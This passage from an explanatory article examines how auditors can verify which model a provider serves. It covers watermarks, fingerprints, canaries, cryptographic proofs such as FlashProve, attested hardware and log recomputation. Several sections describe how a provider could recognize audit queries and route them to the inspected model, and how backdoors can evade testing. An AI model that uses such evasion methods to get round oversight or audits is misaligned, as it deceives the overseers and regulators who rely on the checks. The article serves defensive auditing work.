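where qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, Iₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives 60% to a green token A, 30% to a red token B and 10% to a green token C. L is then 0.7, and the scores are 0.18 for A, −0.21 for B and 0.03 for C. If the teacher had the same probabilities and the strength setting were 5, its new probabilities would be about 87%, 6% and 7%. An ordinary watermark would multiply the chances of A and C by the same factor. This method raises A, which was already a sensible choice, far more than C.

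If the student never learned from the marked answers, about half of its tokens should be green. With n unfinished texts and an observed green share of g, the probability of a result at least this high by chance is no more than

p = exp[−2n(g − 0.5)²].

A green share of 52% gives a p of 0.45 with 1,000 texts, which is no evidence at all, but about 0.0003 with 10,000.

In the main detection test, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5 3B and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. The teacher answered 7,473 school mathematics problems, and the student trained on the answers once. The researchers repeated this with 100 students trained on marked answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. Using only the students' replies, they identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones. With an ordinary watermark that reduced the teacher's accuracy by a similar amount,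 they identified 24%. Zero false alarms among 100 unmarked students is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

A 55% detection rate means the owner would miss nearly half of the students, and a mark strong enough to reach that rate also made the teacher less accurate. The teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a weaker mark. A company wouldn't want to give all its customers worse answers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the replies to accounts it suspects of collecting training data. A student may then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text. The signal weakened as the marked share fell, and with a very small share neither kind of mark was much use.

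The test also favored the owner, who tested the students with new answers to the same problems they had trained on. A real owner might have to guess which problems a student had trained on. Testing a closed service would also be harder if users couldn't supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

### When a student passes for its teacher

An endpoint whose answers carry a teacher model's mark could be running the teacher or a student trained on the teacher's text. The student's mark should be weaker, but fine-tuning or using fewer queries can also weaken the evidence.

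Fingerprints based on style have the same problem. Suppose the company the institute is checking trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of the inspected model, its "teacher", and serves the student under the teacher's name. A closed-set classifier that doesn't have the student in its catalog could easily misidentify it as the teacher. An equality test has a better chance of catching the swap, because even a good student is unlikely to match its teacher's probabilities exactly, but the auditor may need many samples if the imitation is close. Missing trigger marks would also be a warning, though a hidden system prompt can stop genuine marks from working too.

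The mistake could be serious, because a student learns most reliably what its training data covers. The students in the mathematics experiment were trained on thousands of worked solutions, which didn't show how the teacher would respond to a request for help with a weapon. If the institute had tested such requests thoroughly on the teacher and then mistook the student for the teacher, it would be vouching for the safety of a model it had never tested.

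## Can queries alone catch a provider that is trying to pass the test?

Most of the tests described so far assume that the provider treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. A provider can break that assumption by keeping a copy of the inspected model running, using it for any query that looks like it might be a test, and answering the rest with a substitute. This is query-dependent switching, which differs from random mixing, where every query has the same chance of reaching the substitute.

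If the provider recognizes every test and answers it with the inspected model, the fingerprints match, the equality test passes, any trigger marks work, and the log-probabilities have the right signature. More queries or better statistics don't help, because the auditor never sees output from the model that other customers get.

### How strong is the argument?

The argument assumes that answers to some queries reveal little about answers to others, and that the provider can run the inspected model and recognize tests.

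When one set of weights produces every answer, some answers reveal something about the rest. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning on code by asking a model to continue Wikipedia passages. A provider that switches between two models breaks this connection, because the auditor's answers and the customers' answers come from different weights.

The company that the institute wants to check has the inspected model. A relay usually doesn't, but it can buy genuine answers from the official service. In Miao and colleagues' threat model, a relay may check each prompt for signs of an audit and send suspicious ones to the advertised model.

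Sending suspected tests to the claimed model needn't cost much. Suppose the claimed model costs ten times as much per query as the substitute. A relay that sent 5% of all queries to the claimed model would pay 14.5% of what an honest relay pays. If it treated 30% of queries as possible tests, it would still pay only 37%. The relay can therefore send doubtful queries to the claimed model too, since each one adds little cost and missing a test could be very expensive.

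Whether the provider can recognize tests depends largely on the auditor. Many published tests are easy to spot. A standard safety filter flagged half of LLMmap's questions, TRAP's prompts contain strings of meaningless tokens, and some of the cheapest tests send the same short prompt dozens of times. The auditor's account, payment details and timing may also reveal the audit. Regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025).

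At least one large company has reportedly used this approach to change what regulators see. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of ads. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scam ads, and Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This made the problem look smaller to the regulators and spared Meta the cost of checking ads systematically.

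### A safeguard that silently changed some answers

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 showed that a large commercial service can answer some queries with a different model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but separate classifiers screen Fable's requests. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would always tell the user when it did.

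Switching between models can affect a test even when the provider discloses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 82.7%. Fable's score therefore comes from a mixture of two models, although customers buy it under one name.

Anthropic initially hid one of Fable's safeguards from users. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or fine-tuning it slightly. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer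 than 0.1% of organizations.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11 and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison, it apologized and explained that it had hidden the safeguard because an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner. A visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, it said, because users can probe it for weaknesses.

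Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, and nothing suggests it meant to deceive auditors. But the case shows that a provider can screen the requests to a leading model, pick out about 3 in 10,000, and change how the model answers them without telling the user. A provider could use similar methods to pick out suspected tests. The Fable case doesn't show how often it would recognize a carefully disguised one.

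The outcry began after someone read the system card, not after anyone noticed odd answers. An auditor who sent 10,000 queries drawn at random from Fable's traffic would have triggered the safeguard about three times, and one who asked only general questions would probably never have done so. Questions about training large models would have triggered it much more often, but the auditor would have needed a reason to ask them.

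Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A provider with such records could look for an audit in the pattern of an account's queries, even if no single query seemed unusual. An honest provider's safeguards might also react to an audit, because an equality test collects many answers from one model, which could look like distillation. If the fallback is visible, the auditor can at least discard the affected answers.

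### What tested queries reveal about untested ones

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a platform can change its model after an audit without contradicting its earlier answers. The platform uses a classifier to make yes-or-no decisions, and a regulator queries it to measure the difference in approval rates between two groups of people. After the audit, the platform may switch to any other classifier of the type it declared beforehand, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the regulator's queries.

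If that type of classifier is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, the width of the range in which the true difference could lie is

range = 2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the regulator asked about. Suppose each group has 500 people and the regulator asks about 50 from each. Then a and b are both 0.1, and the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The platform could approve all 450 remaining people in the first group and none of the remaining 450 in the second, or the reverse. The formula depends only on how many people the regulator asked about in each group. Choosing them cleverly is therefore no better than choosing them at random.

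Real classifiers aren't always that flexible. The researchers tested four common types on three datasets, with the regulator querying 10% of the data. Simple linear models left the platform very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, but the most flexible models left close to the maximum on two of the three datasets.

These results are about fairness, not model identity. They also assume the platform must repeat its earlier answers if the regulator asks again, which a language model sampling at random won't do word for word. But a provider that can switch between models has much of the flexibility the theorem assumes.

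Auditors can sometimes catch manipulation if they know what honest answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define an auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find. If the platform's answers don't fit any of them, the auditor concludes that the platform is lying. They prove that this check can't work if the platform knows the prior, because it can then pick a model from the set that passes the fairness test.

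The proposed solution is to check the platform's answers against correctly labeled examples that the auditor keeps private. This helped only in some cases. In experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data, a dishonest platform could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With larger audits of up to 5,000 examples, the platform could still hide some unfairness in three of four cases, but the amount fell to zero in the fourth. The task in that case was recognizing smiles, and honest models make so few mistakes on it that false answers stand out.

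The institute has a harder problem than a fairness auditor because it can't keep the expected answers secret. They are the inspected model's answers, and the company has that model. The institute can only hide which queries are tests, who is sending them and when. A secret trigger mark doesn't solve this, because the company can use the marked model to answer any query it suspects is a test, and that model will give the planned answers.

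A company can also attack the identifying signals themselves. In separate work from 2025, Nasery and colleagues found that hosts with a model's weights could defeat nearly all of the ten marking schemes studied. Zhang and colleagues report in another 2026 paper that cheap models can learn to pass as stronger ones.

### Choosing the challenges

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, looks at how many queries an auditor needs to distinguish a trusted copy of GPT-2 from altered versions. The altered versions include fine-tuned models, compressed models, models that adapt to the test, and backdoored models, which behave normally until the input contains a secret trigger. The auditor sends prompts, called challenges, and checks the responses against the trusted copy.

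The choice of challenges mattered more than the type of alteration. One system that switched models could pass when the challenges were repeated tokens, but a single challenge from a mixed set exposed it. A backdoored version passed every ordinary kind of challenge but failed the first one designed with its trigger in mind.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient tester with query access to both the original and altered versions will find any input on which they differ. This result is less useful in practice, since an auditor rarely knows what might trigger the backdoor. An auditor should use several kinds of test and keep new ones in reserve, because a provider that has learned to recognize one kind may miss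 another.

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the number of queries needed to test it may not apply to current models. But the paper's conclusion that no statistical test can rule out switching during an audit doesn't depend on the model's size. If a provider uses the inspected model for every test, a test will catch it no more often than it falsely flags an honest provider.

### Hiding the audit in ordinary use

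To cheat on a test, the provider has to recognize it before answering. If the auditor chooses which answers to check only afterwards, nothing in the query marks it as a test.

Tian's Lineup method can work this way. The turns it audits are ordinary parts of a conversation, and the extra queries go to the official service, where the relay can't see them. To be sure of passing, the relay would have to serve the claimed model in every conversation that someone might later check.

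The institute could recruit volunteers who already use the company's service in their work and check a random sample of their conversations against its own reference copy. The volunteers would have to share private material, and the company must not know who they are. The institute would also have to match the company's settings, since Lineup assumes that both sides use the same sampling parameters and amount of reasoning.

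Coding agents offer more evidence than chat does. They run in a harness, which is software that lets a model read files and run commands, and the customer's own computer can record each action, test result and change to the code. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a verifier that records how the claimed model completes certain tasks in a particular harness, then repeats the tasks periodically or on demand. If the results keep differing from the original record, that is evidence that the remote service has changed models. The provider can't alter the records on the customer's computer, but it sees the prompts, so a fixed set of tasks will probably become easier for it to recognize with each use.

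Repeated audits are useful even without such records. As Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out, a platform can change its model as soon as a one-time audit is over. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of catching the provider, the chance that at least one of ten audits would catch it would be 89%. But a provider that has learned to recognize the auditor's methods will recognize them every time, so the chances aren't independent. The auditor should therefore change the questions, accounts and timing between audits.

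### Canaries and hidden audit sets

A canary is a query for which the auditor already has a trustworthy answer. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper has the auditor mix canaries into a fairness audit, so that a provider that falsifies answers may falsify one of those by mistake. If the provider changes m of n answers and the audit includes k canaries, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

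where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from an ordinary query.

A provider may need to change very few answers to pass. In an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, it can hide a one-percentage-point difference between the groups by changing two answers. With five canaries and a q of 80%, the auditor would catch the provider only 2% of the time.

The paper's solution is to hide which answers the auditor will look at. The provider first answers a much larger set of queries and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones. The provider no longer knows where to make its changes, so it has to make many more.

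Suppose the provider must answer 2,000 queries, of which the auditor will read 400. By the paper's formula, changing 220 answers would be enough to give the provider a 95% chance of passing. The five canaries would then catch it 37% of the time instead of 2%. The formula's number is not necessarily the minimum, so a provider might pass with fewer changes and run less risk of being caught. In experiments on three real datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. On a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the entries, the chance stayed very low even with 50 canaries.

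This protocol needs the provider's cooperation as well as query access. It also wouldn't stop the provider from answering all 2,000 queries with the inspected model and serving its customers something else. The institute might detect this with the canaries if it had already asked the same questions through an ordinary customer account, because the provider's official answers could differ from the ones its customers get. The paper suggests using such an account as one way to obtain the trusted answers. The institute would need to ask each question many times to be sure.

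### How many hidden queries are enough?

A similar formula applies to an audit that secretly samples a service's ordinary queries. Let s be the share of queries that the provider switches to a substitute, and r the share of switched answers that the auditor can recognize. The chance of catching at least one in k independent queries is

P = 1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ.

If the provider switches 0.1% of queries and the auditor can recognize half of the switched answers, each query has a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the provider. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9995), or about 6,000 queries. This is about 3/(sr), where s is the fraction of queries switched and r is the fraction of switched answers the auditor can recognize.

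| Share of queries switched | Queries needed if half of switched answers are recognizable | Queries needed if a tenth are recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.03% | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Sending enough queries without the provider noticing is harder than paying for them. At Fable 5's launch prices, 6,000 queries with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output each would cost $180. If the provider recognizes 90% of the queries as tests, the auditor needs to send 60,000 to get 6,000 that go unrecognized.

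The queries also have to be close to independent. Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, but that traffic came mostly from a few organizations, so 20,000 queries from one ordinary account would probably have missed it. An auditor who recruited organizations at random would have needed about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 0.1% that were affected.

False alarms are another problem. The auditor expects only about three recognizable switched answers among 6,000. Accusing a provider over a single suspicious answer would keep the false alarm rate to 5% only if fewer than about 1 in 117,000 genuine answers looked suspicious. Current methods flag genuine answers far more often. API-TAIL's thresholds of five to eight atypical answers in 200 suggest that, in its least favorable configurations, 1% to 2% of an honest service's answers look atypical. That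 would be 60 to 120 answers in 6,000, so three more wouldn't be noticeable.

The auditor could then resend each suspicious query, perhaps 50 times, and compare the replies with the reference copy's. If switching depends on the query, the repeats should also go to the substitute, which gives an equality test much more data. Checking about 100 suspicious queries would take another 5,000 requests and a stricter threshold for each test, since 100 tests at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about five false alarms. The auditor would have to spread the repeats over many accounts and several weeks, or the provider might notice them and switch back to the inspected model.

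If all 6,000 answers pass, the institute can be 95% confident that the company switches less than 0.1% of queries like those in the sample, as long as half of the switched answers would have been recognizable. For a service that handles 100 million queries a day, 0.1% is still 100,000 answers.

The result doesn't extend to queries unlike those in the sample. If the company switches models only for certain customers, after a certain date or when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the audit includes no such cases, the audit has no chance of catching it, whether it sends 6,000 queries or 6 million. A safety institute is likely to face this problem with the requests it cares about most. Ordinary traffic contains very few serious requests for help with a weapon, so a random sample will probably miss them. If the institute writes such requests itself, they will be the kind a company would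 expect from a safety tester.

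## What further access would settle which model is running?

To rule out a rare or well-hidden switch, an auditor needs evidence that ties a particular answer to particular weights. Queries alone can't supply this, so the provider has to cooperate, usually by first publishing a cryptographic commitment to its weights.

### Committing to a set of weights

The provider runs the weights through a hash function and publishes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights with the same hash, so the provider can't later swap in other weights and claim that they match the published hash. The institute could calculate the hash itself during its inspection, and would then need to keep only that short string of characters after returning the weights.

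Checking an ordinary hash requires the whole file. With a Merkle tree, a checker can verify one part without seeing the rest. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With four blocks, the provider can show what the third contains by revealing that block, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The checker recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. Even if each of 400 billion weights had its own block, the checker would need only 39 hashes to confirm one of them.

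A commitment matches only one exact set of weights, so changing a single weight or quantizing the model breaks the match. The institute therefore has to inspect the same version that the company will serve. A commitment also doesn't prove which model produced an answer, since the company could commit to the inspected model and then serve a different one.

### Proving that the weights produced the answer

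Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof for each answer. It uses a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the provider. According to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), which summarizes the technical report, it works as follows:

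1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. The provider answers a request as usual, so the user doesn't have to wait for the proof.
3. Separate hardware later repeats the calculation and records its steps, including the matrix multiplications and the rounding.
4. The provider turns this record into a proof that the committed weights, applied according to fixed rules, give that output for that input.
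5. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output, without seeing the weights.

A short proof can cover billions of operations because systems of this kind typically encode the record as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the check uses a random point from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false record has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing. A hash function determines the points after the provider commits to the record, so the provider can't choose convenient ones.

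Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

The reported speed of 110 tokens per second counts the prompts as well as the replies. It comes from one H100 chip proving a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in about 223 seconds. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply. Checking every token of the reply took about as long, at a speed of 39 reply tokens per second.

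Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. But 凤凰网 says the comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. The multiple was about 72 for a batch of 24 and 94 at the heaviest load tested. Writing a token normally takes more GPU time than reading one, so the multiple for a complete request is probably lower.

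Proving every answer at this price would be hard to justify, but proving a sample would be cheap. Each proof takes about nine seconds on one chip, which would cost 0.8 cents if the chip rented for $3 an hour. The provider makes each proof after answering, so the auditor can wait until then to request it, and the provider can't use the inspected model only for the answers it will have to prove. If the provider used a different model for 0.1% of answers, 3,000 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of catching it, for about $23 of GPU time. The sample has to come from answers that real customers received, so the institute would still need volunteers or access to the provider's traffic.

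Maverick is also a favorable model to test because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token uses one of 128 "experts" plus one that all tokens share, so about 17 billion parameters are active for each token. FlashProve does work only for the active parameters, and checks that the model picked the right expert without revealing which one. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token would presumably take much longer.

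Even so, this is a large improvement over VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model and produced a 93.6 GB proof that took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, so weaker hardware explains part of the gap.

### What FlashProve can't do yet

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while leading models accept hundreds of thousands or more. An institute could use it to check short questions and answers but not a long document or a coding agent's session.

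FlashProve proves which token gets the highest score in a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals and often pick tokens at random. In one of Anthropic's examples, the ordinary model outputs a boiling time of seven minutes and the whole-number version outputs eight. A valid proof is very strong evidence, but a rounding difference may be why a provider can't prove an answer. To avoid this, the company would have to serve the whole-number version with random sampling turned off, and the institute would have to inspect that version.

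The software could contain errors too. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security. The release includes a slow checking program written in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that the fast one matches the protocol in every case. The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantee either, but that matters less to the institute because an error there might leak information about the weights but couldn't make a correct checking program accept a false proof.

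### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

Another way to reduce the cost is to check only part of the calculation. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, described a protocol that cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to the weights beforehand, and with each answer it also commits to the network's activations. The activation of neuron j should be

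aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the committed weights, and φ is a fixed function. The checker picks a neuron in the last layer at random, asks the provider to reveal the numbers in this equation, and does the sum. The checker then moves to one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the test, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Suppose two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 feed into the chosen neuron, their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The chosen neuron's activation should be 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. If the provider's record has 0.9, the check fails.

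Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing isolated neurons. In their experiments, however, the differences between two models usually showed up only in late layers, so a random test in an early layer would often have passed the wrong model. Their method avoids this by following a path from the output back to the input. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, no model with very different behavior passed.

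The guarantee is weaker than FlashProve's because it covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the inspected model. A lightly fine-tuned copy might pass. For language models, the researchers also leave open the problem of a provider that alters the answer itself without running another model. Each check reveals some weights and activations, which a company with a secret model might refuse to allow. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, also aims for a middle ground between fingerprints and full proofs, but only for open-weight models.

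### Hardware that reports what it is running

Attested hardware relies on the chip instead of a mathematical proof. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the software, then signs a report containing the hash with a key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

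Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language model service this way. The processor measures the operating system's core and a small startup program, which checks the rest of the disk. The program that runs the model then hashes the weights, and the institute can compare that hash with the one it calculated during its inspection. The program also creates its own encryption key, so a user can confirm that the connection ends inside the measured program. The weights can stay secret, but the program's code has to be public, because otherwise it could pass some queries to another model without anyone knowing.

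They measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Ordinary service | Attested service | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

A busy service would therefore lose about 3% of its output, a small enough loss to make covering every answer practical. But an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held in May 2026, reports that current systems are mostly unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

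An attestation covers only the connection that someone checks. A company could send the institute's queries to an attested server and everyone else's to an ordinary one. To prevent this, customers' own software would have to check the attestation each time it connects, which it could do automatically.

The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer to design it properly and keep the signing keys safe. A more serious problem for the institute is that the company it wants to check may own the building, and so have physical access to the chip. According to the workshop summary, this hardware typically gives only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A company that extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false report, and the institute could not tell from the report alone that it was false.

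Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a security chip measures each stage of startup, and a separate server releases the keys to the encrypted weights only if the measurements are correct. Anthropic wants to protect weights and customer data, and it relies on its computing suppliers for physical security. An institute that sees the operator as a possible attacker can't do the same, so it would need its own people on site or enclosures that show signs of tampering.

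### Running the query again

An auditor could also have the company log its queries and answers, and could then rerun a random sample of them on a reference copy of the model. This needs no special chips or heavy cryptography. It takes much less compute than a proof, because the reference copy can process the whole logged answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. At FlashProve's multiple of 72, an auditor could rerun about 70 requests with the GPU time needed to prove one.

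Even if a provider is running the model it claims to run, a rerun may not match the original, because of the same rounding differences that affect greedy decoding. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a mixture-of-experts model may also send a token to a different expert on the rerun. Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that handles such differences.

An auditor can handle randomness in sampling more easily if the log records the random numbers the service used. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and the software writes "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6, and "no" otherwise. If rounding on the auditor's hardware moves that boundary to 0.601, the rerun will differ only when the random number falls between the two values, or about once in 1,000 tokens. A substitute that gives "yes" a probability of 58% would differ about once in 50. If every token were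 like this one, 10,000 logged tokens would contain about 10 mismatches for the genuine model and 200 for the substitute. At each step, the auditor should give the model the logged text instead of the rerun's own output, so that one mismatch doesn't change everything after it.

The provider must not be able to pick the random numbers afterwards, or it could choose ones that make a substitute model's answer look right. To prevent this, the software could calculate them from the query and a value the auditor supplied in advance.

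Recomputation depends on a complete and honest log. A company that logged only the inspected model's answers would pass every rerun, even if it also served users another model. Volunteers could check that their own conversations appear in the log as they received them, and the company could publish a daily hash of the log so that any later change to old entries would be detectable. The auditor also needs access to private conversations and a reference copy of the model, which the company might allow only inside a secure facility.

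Anchuri and colleagues describe another form of recomputation for when two parties disagree. Two servers, at least one of which must be honest, run the same query. If their results differ, they compare their calculations at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one small step remains, which a referee can calculate. Finding that step in a trillion-step calculation would take about 40 rounds.

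The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost | Auditor sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | The cryptography and the checking program | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill | No |
| Sampled proof | The cryptography, and that any cheating involves a clearly different model | Milliseconds per answer | A few at a time |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, its keys and the site's physical security | About 3% of a busy service's output, for a small model | No |
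| Recomputation | The log and the people running the reference copy | One extra pass per sampled answer | Yes, or a trusted third party does |

If an institute doesn't trust the company, full proofs offer the best guarantee, but they don't yet work for the long contexts and ordinary arithmetic that commercial services use. Recomputation is probably the most practical choice today if the company will share its logs and allow a reference copy.

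### What a verified answer leaves open

All of these methods can show which weights produced a given answer, but not that the operator acted on it. A company could get a cautious recommendation from the approved model, keep the proof, and then follow the advice of another model running elsewhere.

A company could also show only the proofs that suit it. One use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is proving that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. Such a proof would be good evidence that the search happened, but the company could have left out an earlier search that found a flaw.

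Regulators who want to limit the training of new models have the same problem. They could ask a company to prove that its chips were answering queries during a certain period. According to 凤凰网, such proofs can't rule out that the company was training on other chips at the same time. A regulator would also need to know how many chips the company has and what each one was doing.

### Checks between rival governments

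Governments may want to confirm that a rival's deployed model is the one that inspectors evaluated. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the evaluation through the public service, which requires only query access, but small differences in score are hard to interpret. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, two runs will differ by no more than five percentage points about 95% of the time. The inspectors would need 12,500 questions to narrow this to one point. A rival could also recognize the evaluation and answer it with the approved model.

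An ambiguous mismatch is more dangerous between rivals than between a customer and a supplier. If two governments each ran 500 checks a year with a 1% false alarm rate, each would see about five apparent violations a year even if the other complied fully. Either might accuse the other, or leave the agreement, over a software update. If both got used to false alarms, a government that was cheating could blame its mismatches on new equipment. An agreement should therefore specify in advance which version and arithmetic count as the approved model, how large a difference to accept, and how to repeat a failed check.

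Governments also have more resources for physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that when the adversary is a government, reports from trusted chips inside its own data center are probably not enough on their own. It suggests adding sensors that measure power use or other physical signs of activity. The sensors give only a rough picture, but they are harder to manipulate through software and reveal fewer commercial secrets.

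Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organization, has proposed starting with the chips' memory. Inspectors would check what a machine's memory holds or require cryptographic proof that its contents have been erased. If they could account for nearly all the memory, little room would be left for an undeclared model. This is one of several proposals meant to avoid replacing or modifying hardware in existing data centers, so that an agreement would be easier to accept.

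### Where fingerprints still help

An auditor can use a fingerprint or an equality test as a cheap first screen. Miao and colleagues' test of a reseller costs less than five cents, so an auditor could run it on hundreds of services and ask for logs or proofs only from those that fail. This would catch careless substitution, such as a reseller selling a small open model as GPT-4o-mini. But auditors shouldn't rely on the screen alone to choose whom to investigate, because a provider that tries to pass it may well succeed.

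Fingerprints are also the only option when the provider won't cooperate. An unofficial reseller that hides its suppliers won't publish a commitment, and neither will someone running a stolen model.

Equality tests can also cross-check the stronger methods. If a company had extracted a signing key and was attaching false hardware reports to a substitute model's answers, an equality test might still show that those answers didn't fit the inspected model, because the test relies on the text and not on the chip. It could also reveal an error in a proof-checking program.
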